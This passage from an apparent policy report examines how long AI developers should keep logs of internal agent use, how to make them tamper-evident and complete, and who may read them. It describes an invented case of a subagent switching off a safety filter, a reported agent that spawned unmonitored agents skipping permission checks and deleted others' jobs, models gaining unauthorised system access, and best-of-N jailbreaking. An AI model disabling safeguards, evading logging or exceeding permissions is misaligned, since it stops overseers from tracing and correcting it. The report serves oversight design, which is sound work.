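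Developers could replace these guesses with data if they recorded when each fault occurred and when someone found it. This would take a few years, and the data would again be biased if developers deleted their logs too early to date the faults that took longest to find. It makes sense to start with a longer retention period and shorten it if the data allow, because lengthening it later would not recover deleted entries.

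### What storage would cost

Agents produce a lot of text, so keeping full prompts and outputs for a long time could be expensive. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Converting that figure into bytes requires a price for text. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's newest frontier model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

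Output costs five times as much as input, so the log would grow fastest if the researcher spent the day's whole $2,400 on input, which would buy 300 million tokens. The log would then grow by 1.2 gigabytes a day, assuming four bytes per token. Keeping one day's log for a year would cost about 29 cents, assuming storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Over 250 working days, the researcher would use $600,000 of AI and add 300 gigabytes to the archive.

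| Retention period | Archive per median researcher | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 150 GB | $36 |
| 12 months | 300 GB | $72 |
| 24 months | 600 GB | $144 |
| 36 months | 900 GB | $216 |
| 10 years | 3,000 GB | $720 |

Storing even ten years of logs would cost about 0.12% of what the researcher spends on AI in one year. The earlier GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the same spending at those prices would produce less text to store.

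An agent rereads its earlier conversation at almost every step, so a log that copied out the whole conversation each time could be much larger. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed and cached. If the researcher spent the full $2,400 a day on such rereading, that would buy six billion tokens, or 24 gigabytes. Storing each passage once and letting later entries point to it would avoid the duplication. Even with the duplication, twelve-month retention would cost only $1,440 a year per researcher.

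The median also doesn't show how much the heaviest users use. Udinmwen reported that top researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. If 5,000 people used AI at that rate, a year of their logs would fill about 14 million gigabytes and cost roughly $3.5 million a year to store. The AI use itself would cost nearly $29 billion at list prices.

Any such estimate will soon be out of date. In mid-August the median researcher's use was a little over $600 a day, a quarter of the later figure. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, valued this use at list prices and found that it had recently been doubling at roughly that rate. Rapid growth makes long retention relatively cheaper. If the volume of text doubles every month, the last six months contain more than 98% of all the text ever logged, so extending retention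 from six months to two years adds less than 2% to the archive. Once growth stops, the same extension would quadruple the archive. Falling token prices raise the developer's storage cost per dollar of use, because each dollar then buys more text.

Besides paying for raw storage, a company has to index the archive, back it up, protect it from theft and pay people to run it. According to the SEC's figures, staff time costs the average broker far more than storage. Even if these expenses multiplied the cost of usage logs by fifty, twelve months of retention would still take less than 1% of the AI budget. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to object to long retention, though developers can reasonably object because of privacy, secrecy or the risk of theft.

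### Training runs

The $2,400 covers a researcher's use of agents, not the calls a training program makes by itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts millions of tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. People rarely read any given attempt.

Suppose a large run produces 100 trillion tokens of attempts. At four bytes each, that is 400,000 gigabytes, which would cost $96,000 a year to store. A developer could afford this for its main runs, but it may also carry out thousands of smaller experiments. One more attempt at a mathematics problem has little value as evidence, so keeping a random sample would usually be enough.

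If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the run contains ten billion attempts, and a 1% sample would keep 100 million of them. A fault that affected one attempt in a thousand would appear about 100,000 times in the sample. But a single strange attempt would have a 99% chance of being left out, so the developer should also keep any attempt that its monitoring software flagged. It should keep the complete set for a few months in case a tester finds something the software missed.

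Developers should keep the record of a training run longer than an ordinary log entry, because a fault in training stays in the model for as long as people use it. The record lists the configuration, the training data, the code version, the people and agents that started or changed the run, and the models it produced. It is small, and the hypothetical investigator would want it before anything else. The retention period could start when the developer retires the model, following the example of the rules for brokers' supervision manuals and New York's abandoned rule on test records.

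Deciding when a model has really gone is difficult. In the invented case, the company had already used the damaged model to help build two others, so retiring the first would not end its influence. But if every generation of models helps to build the next, a rule that counts all descendants would never let a record expire. A fixed limit, perhaps ten years after the run, would be arbitrary but workable. The rule could instead count only models trained directly on the damaged model's output, but it would then miss a model whose training code the damaged model wrote.

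The developer would also need the model snapshots if it wanted to re-run an incident. A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and costs $40 a month to keep. Training can produce hundreds of intermediate snapshots, so a developer would sensibly keep only those that staff or agents used. These include the 27 February snapshot, which the subagent was running on.

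### One period or several?

A single retention period for all logs is easy to state and check. An inspector can ask for an entry from eleven months ago and see whether it is there. But the same period applies to both a recruiter's request to polish an e-mail and an edit to a training configuration. If it is long enough for the edit, the company also keeps years of employees' everyday prompts, which are of little use to an investigator and reveal a lot about the people who wrote them.

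A tiered schedule keeps different records for different periods. For instance, a developer might keep the content of ordinary calls for twelve months, and their metadata and approvals for three years. If a call changed a model, its training data, or somebody's permissions, the developer would keep the complete entry for three years. Unlike Italy's exception for organised crime, this schedule depends on facts that the logging software can record at the time, so nobody has to guess which changes will matter.

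The schedule would also extend retention when someone flags an incident. The developer would keep the relevant entries until the investigation ended, as it would under a preservation order, but without waiting for an official to issue one. The extension would give investigators time to work, but it would not protect the logs of undiscovered incidents, so it cannot replace a sufficiently long basic period. In the model above, a six-month rule preserves the logs of 78% of incidents with or without extensions.

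The table applies four rules to the invented case. The subagent switched off the filter on 3 March 2026, and a tester noticed in early November. The other two columns show which logs would remain if the tester had noticed later.

| Rule | Found in November 2026 | Found in May 2027 | Found in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months for everything | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 months for everything | Everything, until March 2027 | Nothing | Nothing |
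| 24 months for everything | Everything, until March 2028 | Everything, until March 2028 | Nothing |
| Tiered, with extension | Everything, until the investigation ends | The complete entry for the edit; metadata and approvals for the other steps | The same as in May 2027 |

In the actual timeline, keeping logs for twelve months is enough to find the entry but leaves only four months to investigate. The oldest entries, which may show how the agent received its instructions, expire first. The extension keeps them from being deleted during the investigation. It has to cover a broad set of entries at first, because in November nobody yet knows that a filter caused the problem. If the developer froze only the entries that mentioned safety tests, it might delete the one about slow data loading. It should freeze every entry involving the model's training data or configuration, then release those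 that prove irrelevant.

If the discovery came in May 2027, the twenty-four-month rule would work better than the tiered one because it would preserve the content of all nine hours, so the investigator could see what the main agent had asked its other subagents to do. Under the tiered schedule, the investigator would know what the edit was, what the subagent wrote about it and what summary the engineer approved, but would have only metadata for most of the surrounding steps. About 3% of discoveries take fourteen months or more under the simple model, and about 6% under the mixture. Whether those cases justify keeping everyone's prompts for another year depends mainly on how intrusive the prompts are and who can read them.

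Tiers also create more work and more room for error. The software has to recognise when a call changes the training configuration, even if an agent does so indirectly by editing a script that the configuration loads. Entries that the software can't classify reliably should be kept for the longer period. But if there are too many categories, staff may stop sorting entries and keep everything for the longest period, as some brokers do with messages they are free to delete. A schedule meant to protect privacy therefore needs maximum periods as well as minimum ones, as the Data Retention Directive had.

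The company's control over flags is a more serious problem. A manager who suspects that a fault would be embarrassing could leave it unflagged and let the entries expire. The rule should therefore name events that extend retention automatically, such as a failed safety test, a withdrawn test result, an employee's written complaint or an official's request. These events should include more than the serious incidents that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to report, because the contaminated test in the invented case was not one of those incidents.

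Extensions also need limits, because a developer that always had some investigation open could otherwise make the exception permanent, as France has in practice done with telecom retention for national security. Portugal lets the authorities renew a three-month preservation order for up to a year. An investigation into a damaged model might reasonably take longer than that, but a rule could still require the developer to justify each renewal in writing and say which entries it still needs.

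## What format would let an outsider trust the logs?

A retention period does little to help an outsider if the developer can rewrite log entries or if its systems never recorded some of the activity. An outsider needs a log to have integrity (nobody has changed it), completeness (nothing is missing) and usability (an examiner can search it), and a log can have any one of these without the others.

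WORM storage provides integrity but is hard to search. The audit-trail alternative is easier to use, but it provides integrity only if the people who control the database cannot also edit the trail. Neither format ensures that the logs are complete, because neither can preserve a message that never entered the archive.

### Fingerprints and chains

Cryptographic logs let people detect changes by calculation but do not prevent them. They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is one word or a whole film. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

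In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. In a toy version, the numbers 25, 60, 14 and 81 stand for steps 411 to 414 of the invented agent session, where step 412 is the edit that turned off the filter. For each new hash, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first hash is 25. The second is 41, the remainder when 7 × 25 + 60 = 235 is divided by 97.

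| Step | Entry | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes step 412 to 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 412 | 60 | 41 | 42 |
| 413 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| 414 | 81 | 54 | 6 |

If someone at the company alters step 412 in November, an examiner who recalculates the chain gets 42 where the log has 41, and every later fingerprint fails to match too. The toy calculation is easy to cheat because replacing 60 with 157 leaves the same remainder. With SHA-256, nobody can find such a substitute.

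### Proving that one entry belongs

An examiner needs every entry in a chain to check it, but a Merkle tree lets a company prove that one entry belongs to a log without handing over the rest.

In a log of four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, AB, and those of C and D into CD. It then combines AB and CD into a single hash called the root. To prove that C belongs to the log, the company gives the examiner C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The examiner hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root she already holds, C is one of the entries from which that root was computed.

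This proof took two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The developer could prove that the filter edit was genuine without showing anyone the recruiter's chats.

### Why someone outside must hold a fingerprint

A person who can alter step 412 can usually recalculate the later fingerprints too. The altered chain of 25, 42, 17 and 6 is consistent. A shortened chain that stops at step 413 is also consistent, because no later entry depends on the missing one. An examiner can detect either change only if someone outside the company received the original final fingerprint, 54, before the change was made.

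The company could therefore send its latest root to a regulator or auditor at fixed intervals. The recipient would learn almost nothing about the log's contents but could later check whether the log still produced the same root. This would also expose a company that showed different versions of its log to two regulators.

The interval between deliveries determines how long the company has to rewrite an entry unnoticed. With hourly deliveries, the company would have had 28 minutes after the edit at 14:32, but the engineer had no reason to rewrite anything until November. The roots for a year would take about 280 kilobytes. They would also prevent backdating, since nobody could later add an approval unnoticed to a batch whose root the regulator already had. The regulator would have to follow up on late deliveries, because a company could use a delay to finish a rewrite.

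The recipient need not be a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, a hash chain with WORM storage is enough for an internal audit. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public register of hashes may be simpler and cheaper. A blockchain is most useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. A logging law could name the recipient, so AI developers would rarely need a blockchain.

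### What the prototype achieved

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. The prototype intercepts each tool call an agent makes and adds an entry to a hash chain. After every 100 entries, it builds a Merkle tree, combines its root with that of the previous batch, and posts the result to a blockchain. The hash chain holds hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool's name. The prototype stores the contents of each call separately, encrypted if the operator wants to disclose them selectively.

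The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary text log. That delay is negligible next to the time an agent spends reading a file or waiting for a server. The projected cost of posting fingerprints for 100,000 entries was $2.30 on a network built on the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. An ordinary log showed no sign of the tampering. The hash chain exposed every reordering but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, because it had no later entry that would reveal a change to the last one. Adding Merkle trees exposed those remaining changes. Only the full system, with fingerprints posted outside, exposed an internally consistent second version of the log. There were no false alarms.

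These detection rates mostly follow from the mathematics, so they are better evidence that the code works than that the approach would withstand a determined insider. Most of the log entries were synthetic. The only real ones were 38 steps from five runs of a coding agent, which the researchers used to measure speed and storage. They did not compare the blockchain with cheaper ways of lodging a fingerprint.

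The prototype also passes every entry through a single writer on one computer. A frontier developer would probably need many chains running in parallel, and an outsider would need a reliable list of them, since the company could otherwise leave out a whole chain. A valid hash doesn't guarantee that an entry is true, because someone who takes over the recorder can write false entries from then on and the hashes will still match.

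### The action that nobody logged

Suppose the subagent's edit had bypassed the recorder. The toy chain would go from step 411 to step 413, giving the fingerprints 25, 92 and 46. The company would send 46 to the regulator, and every later check would succeed. The chain would have no gap, because the software calculates each fingerprint from whatever entry it received last.

Numbering the entries helps only a little in detecting missing ones. If the recorder assigns the numbers, the next entry gets the number the missing one would have had. If the agent's own software numbers each step before sending it, a step lost on the way leaves a gap, but an agent run outside that software produces no numbers and so leaves no gap.

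*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not try to guarantee complete logs. It suggests that a developer could later run the gateway for tool calls inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had modified the gateway, although there might still be ways to bypass it.

Anthropic discovered a large gap of this kind in its own records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had used these platforms to talk to models or rate their answers, in around 133 million exchanges.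 A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of safety flags, so reviewers received no flags.

A hash chain would not have exposed this, because the record of flags for these conversations was empty, as it would have been if nobody had asked anything dangerous. In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

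The raw transcripts survived, however, so Anthropic could do the missing check afterwards. It had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses.

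That result depends heavily on the model's judgment, because staff read only 92 transcripts. But Anthropic could not have done the check at all without the transcripts, and if it had kept them for only 30 days, it would have lost ten of the eleven months. Metadata alone would have shown who used the platforms and when, but not whether anyone had asked about weapons.

Recording only the flags was a weak design. The log should record the result of each call's safety check as "passed", "flagged" or "not run". An unbroken series of "not run" entries would have been much easier to notice than an absence of flags.

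The same risk report describes a smaller failure, which the commentator Zvi (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident, and might not have noticed a less disruptive mistake.

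AI use that isn't monitored may still be logged. Anthropic excludes some non-coding uses from its automated monitoring but says it logs most of that traffic. Its stated goal is an "eyes on everything" state, in which it collects and keeps logs for all critical AI development. Zvi judges that Anthropic is still some way from achieving the wider set of safeguards that includes this goal.

### Counting the calls twice

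A developer can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with a count from a separate system. The simplest comparisons use records the developer already has. If Anthropic had compared the number of transcripts with the number of safety-check results, it would have found millions of transcripts without a result. In the invented case, every change in the configuration file's history should match an entry in the usage log.

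Compute metering could provide a broader check. The servers that run a model can measure how long their chips were busy and how much text they produced. If the log contains 9.5 billion tokens of output for one week but the servers counted 10 billion, about 5% of the output is missing. Separate totals for each cluster and model would help to locate the missing output, which could come from a research server or testing tool that nobody had connected to the log.

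The comparison would be too coarse to reveal a single missing call. Crashes and retries would cause small differences even at an honest company, so the developer would have to tolerate some. With a tolerance of 1%, up to 100 million tokens a week could go unlogged, enough to hide many sessions like the subagent's. Chip time is even harder to compare, because different models and tasks use different amounts of it.

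The meter must also work independently of the logging software. If one setting can switch off both, as happened with Anthropic's blocking and flagging, matching totals are little evidence that the logs are complete. A cloud provider that rents chips to the developer could supply a count of chip time that the developer does not control, though it would not show what anyone had asked the model.

Test calls can find gaps that are too small for metering to detect. An inspector asks staff to make 150 harmless calls on days the logging team does not know about, then requests the entries a month later. If the log randomly misses 2% of calls, the chance that at least one test call is missing is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95%. Real gaps are unlikely to be random and tend to affect one tool or one group of users, so the test calls should cover every route staff and agents use, including temporary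 research tools. This method cannot test a route the inspector does not know about.

### Finding what the log contains

A complete log still has to be searchable. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and that the search had missed a set. It found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident, from January.

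Anthropic had kept the evidence but could not reliably tell whether it had searched all of it. In a letter from his office (2026), Rep. Casar asked the company which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A company with an index of every run, listing its date, model, purpose and internet access, could answer the question about coverage quickly and define the set of transcripts to search.

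Separate fields also make individual entries easier to find. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested this by planting failures in synthetic logs. A text search for the safety rule that had evaluated a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them right, while a search of the safety-rule field returned only the right one. A text search for the instruction that had delegated the action returned 13 matches, again with one right, while the structured log led directly to it. The same researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, so real investigators would probably gain less. But an investigator who does not yet know that a filter caused the problem will need many searches, and the false matches will accumulate.

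### Deleting an entry without breaking the log

A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with a duty to delete. The tiered schedule would delete the contents of ordinary calls after twelve months, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The developer can delete the contents and leave their hashes in the chain if the contents are in an editable store, but not if they are on WORM storage. Backups may also hold copies.

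Encryption lets a developer delete an entry's contents without breaking the hash chain. The developer encrypts each entry's contents before archiving them and keeps the keys elsewhere. To delete an entry, it destroys that entry's key. Every copy of the contents is then unreadable, but the hashes in the chain still match, so an examiner can verify the surrounding entries.

Destroying an entry's key works only if nobody can calculate that key again. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software calculates a key for each batch from a master secret, and then a key for each entry from the batch key. Anyone with the batch key can recreate a destroyed entry key, so the developer must destroy or replace the batch key too. The same is true of the master secret, which could be used to recreate the batch key. Generating a random key for each entry would avoid this and add perhaps 32 bytes per entry. Separate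 keys for contents and metadata would let the developer delete the prompt after one year and the rest after three.

Destroying the key may not count as erasure under data protection law. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, and says the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. An entry with unreadable contents may still show that Engineer 204 consulted the model at 12:40 about something the company classified as personal. A forgotten copy of the key, or a future advance in breaking encryption, could make the contents readable again.

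The hash itself can also reveal the contents if they are short and predictable, because someone could hash likely guesses until one matched. Adding a random number to the contents before hashing, and destroying that number along with the key, would prevent this.

Letting the company destroy keys also lets it destroy evidence. If a manager deleted the key to the filter entry, the chain would still pass every check, but nobody could read the entry. The log should therefore record each key's destruction, the person responsible and the reason. An order to preserve entries has to cover their keys, and an outside custodian could hold a second copy of the keys until the retention period ends.

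### A minimum specification

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a log format for agents that write software. Both work at JFrog, a software company, and they describe the design but don't report how it performs in use. Their format is a reasonable starting point because it records the model the user requested separately from the version that ran, and links each session to the one that started it. But it makes that link and the agent's identity optional. A rule for AI developers should require both, or an investigator might be unable to trace the filter edit from the subagent back to the main agent and the engineer.

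Combined with the safeguards above, a minimum specification might look like this:

| Part | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Clock | Date and time in UTC, in the international ISO 8601 format, from synchronised clocks; both the time of the event and the time the recorder received it |
| Order | A unique number for each entry, and step numbers that the agent's software assigns before sending |
| People and agents | Separate identifiers for the person who set the task, the agent, each subagent and any automated program that made the call |
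| Sessions | An identifier for the session and for the session that started it |
| Software | Version of the agent software; model requested and exact model snapshot used |
| Authority | Permissions in force; who approved the action and what text they saw |
| Contents | Prompt, output, tool calls with their full arguments, and results, including refused and failed calls; for material read, a copy or a reference with its hash |
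| Safety checks | The outcome of each check, including "not run" |
| Integrity | Hash of the previous entry; a Merkle root sent to an outside recipient every hour |
| Completeness | Regular comparison with separate counts, with an explanation of any difference above a fixed tolerance |
| Deletion | A separate random key for each entry's contents; an entry recording each key's destruction |
| Export | A signed file in a common, documented format, with the proofs needed to verify it and a version people can read |

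If two clocks differ by a few seconds, a subagent could appear to act before it received its instruction. The step numbers and session identifiers still let an investigator reconstruct the order of events, at least within a session.

The specification must also define exactly how the software writes each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, two programs might store the same number as "1" and "1.0", or put the fields in a different order, and get different hashes from identical information. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this with a strict version of CBOR, a compact data format, but an examiner would also want the entries in a format that ordinary software can open.

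Kainan and Hershman's export uses in-toto, an open format for signed statements about how software was made. The signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. They acknowledge that it does not show that the file is complete or true. Each export should therefore list the models, tools, clusters and dates it covers, and any known gaps, so that an examiner can check the list against the separate counts.

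## What should limit the scope of the logs and access to them?

A log that met this specification would show, hour by hour, how a company builds its models and what its staff ask them. It would be as valuable to thieves and rival developers as to investigators. The CJEU objected to how the Data Retention Directive dealt with scope, access, purpose, authorisation, security and destruction. Anyone drafting a rule for AI logs has to decide how strict to be on each of these points.

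| Question | Weak safeguard | Strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which models and uses does the log cover? | "Significant" AI use, as the company defines it | Models and uses that the law names; contents only where the caller could affect a model, its training data, its safeguards or somebody's permissions; metadata for other calls |
| Who may read it? | Staff with a business need | A few named readers who do not manage the people in the log; a record of every reading that the readers cannot change |
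| For what purpose? | "Safety and compliance" | A closed list, such as finding out who or what changed a model; an explicit ban on using the log for performance reviews, marketing or training models |
| On whose authorisation? | The reader's own manager | An independent person who receives a written request naming the entries and the reason; for officials, a subpoena that the developer can contest |
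| How does the company secure it? | "Reasonable measures", weighed against their cost | Encrypted contents, with the keys stored elsewhere; searches inside a closed workspace; no bulk copies |
| When does the company destroy it? | "When no longer needed" | Automatic destruction on a fixed date, including backups and investigators' copies; written exceptions that expire |

### Scope by what the caller can reach

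Any exclusion from the log gives people a way to hide misuse. If a rule covered only unreleased models, staff could turn off a released model's filters and use it unlogged. If it covered only engineers, it would miss an agent that a lawyer had started. It would be better to base logging on what the caller can access. An agent that can edit code, training data or permissions should be logged in full, whoever started it. For a recruiter's chatbot with no such access, the log could hold the time, the user and the model but not the conversation.

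This is stricter than the tiered schedule, which would keep the recruiter's prompts for twelve months. But if the recruiter asked the chatbot how to copy the company's model weights, the log would contain only a line of metadata. The developer should therefore also keep any conversation that its safety checks flag. Some flags will be false alarms, but each would preserve only one innocent conversation.

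### Keeping everything first and setting limits later

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its customers' conversations, before anyone had settled who could read them or when the duty would end. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023, alleging that it trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Decoder reported that the Times and other publishers later accused OpenAI of destroying evidence by automatically deleting chats. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to learn whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

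The order covered far more people than those who had asked ChatGPT for newspaper articles. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says it applied to everyone on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to developers who used the company's models through its programming interface (API). The order exempted Enterprise and Edu customers, and it did not affect businesses with zero-data-retention contracts, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it even covered supposedly temporary chats. It also applied to future chats, so in practice this preservation order worked like a retention mandate for one company.

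OpenAI called the demand "vastly overbroad" and said it rested on speculation and broke the company's privacy promises. It also warned that keeping deleted chats longer would create new risks of a breach. According to Dataconomy, the company also raised engineering difficulties and conflicts with the GDPR, but the district judge rejected those arguments because OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

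Months later, OpenAI and the publishers agreed that from 26 September 2025 OpenAI would no longer have to keep new chats, and Judge Wang confirmed this on 9 October, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the saved chats, and only to meet legal obligations.

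In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised chats. She found that the company had not explained how handing them over would put users' privacy at risk when a protective order applied (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). She later refused to reconsider, citing several privacy safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). The chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025).

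All of the sampled chats therefore predated the preservation order. Most would probably have survived without it, because OpenAI normally keeps a saved chat until its user deletes it. The sample is weak evidence that keeping everybody's deleted chats was worthwhile. It does suggest a narrower order the court could have made at the start, such as preserving one deleted chat in a hundred.

Sampling works well for questions about frequency, such as how often a model reproduces newspaper articles. The Times had wanted access to all the chats to show trends over time. OpenAI cited a computer scientist who considered 20 million a statistically valid sample. But a sample would almost certainly miss a single event such as the filter edit, so a rule for internal logs has to limit access and purpose more tightly than collection.

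### Thirty days of customers' prompts

In June 2026, Anthropic set such limits in advance for logs of customers' use of its models, but not for logs of its own use. Some business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which an AI company analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. From 9 June, Anthropic stopped honouring these agreements for its strongest models, which it calls "Mythos-class", and stored prompts and outputs from those models for 30 days. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

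Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A system that checks each request and immediately discards it cannot detect this pattern, or the pattern of an espionage or extortion campaign spread over many sessions.

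By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log that they could not suppress recorded each access. Software deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. The wide exception for flagged data weakened the protection of the 30-day limit. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years and had discretion over the flagging process.

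Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, one of the models the rule covered. The ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its private test questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with their privacy obligations. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it too.

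In August, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero retention for approved business customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for misuse across related requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers behind it.

In September Anthropic changed who holds the data. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and audit logs. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any flags to the customer to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay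 in your cloud* points out that this makes a regulated firm responsible for staffing the alert queue. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that software has to read the data in order to scan it, wherever the data are stored. When the paper appeared, neither company had explained how such scanning would work or published an independent audit. The CJEU likewise treats an automated search of everyone's data as an intrusion in itself. A rule on who may read internal logs should therefore cover software as well as people. If an agent searches the log for an investigator, the access record should show the agent's query and what it opened.

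Only part of Anthropic's scheme carries over to internal use. A company that can record every time a reviewer opens a customer's prompt can also record every time one opens an engineer's prompt. Commercial pressure to limit the logs would also be weaker if they left out customers' data, because customers could not then object that the logs contain their secrets. But the 30-day limit does not carry over, because 30 days is long enough to spot an attack in progress but too short to trace an old fault.

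Letting the customer hold the logs works because the customer usually wants to catch whoever stole its password. A developer that held its own logs and keys and received its own alerts would be monitoring itself, and it might prefer not to follow up a flag that could delay a release. For internal use, flags should therefore also go to someone outside the team whose work they concern, and in serious cases to someone outside the company.

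### Should officials hold a copy?

A regulator could avoid relying on the developer by collecting the logs itself. American securities regulators have tried both arrangements. For decades they asked brokers for details of trades on blue paper forms. An electronic system, still called "blue sheets", replaced the forms in the late 1980s. Brokers have ten business days to answer a request. The system covers only completed trades, so it cannot show spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to create a false impression of demand.

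The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database to which exchanges and brokers report every order, along with each change, cancellation and trade. It links these events across markets. The SEC called for the database in 2012, but the exchanges did not finish it until July 2024. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), while the 2016 plan had anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year. The SEC had expected it to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025, and about $156 million for 2026 after the SEC relaxed some requirements.

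The original plan also put customers' personal details in the database. In 2020 the SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also exempted them from collecting most American customers' names, addresses and years of birth. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) made both exemptions permanent in January 2026, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and provided for deleting details already in the database.

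The database still gives each customer the same code at every broker. An official who sees a suspicious series of orders can follow that code across markets, see which brokers reported the orders and ask them for the customer's name. The SEC decided that storing names centrally was no longer worth the risk, because attackers had become more sophisticated and officials could get names from brokers fairly efficiently.

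An AI regulator could divide the records in a similar way. It would hold the hourly fingerprints and perhaps a list of the developer's models and training runs. The developer would keep the prompts and outputs, and an official would need a reason to request particular entries. Central storage is also less useful for AI than for securities trading, where manipulation can spread over many brokers and exchanges and only a linked database shows all of it. An internal AI incident usually happens inside one company, whose own log already links the steps, so putting several rivals' research records in one government database would create a large risk for little benefit.

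A stronger argument for a central copy is that a fingerprint can show that a developer has destroyed its log but cannot restore the entries. The developer could therefore deposit an encrypted copy of its most important entries, such as changes to training runs, with an outside custodian. Neither the custodian nor the regulator should be able to open the copy alone.

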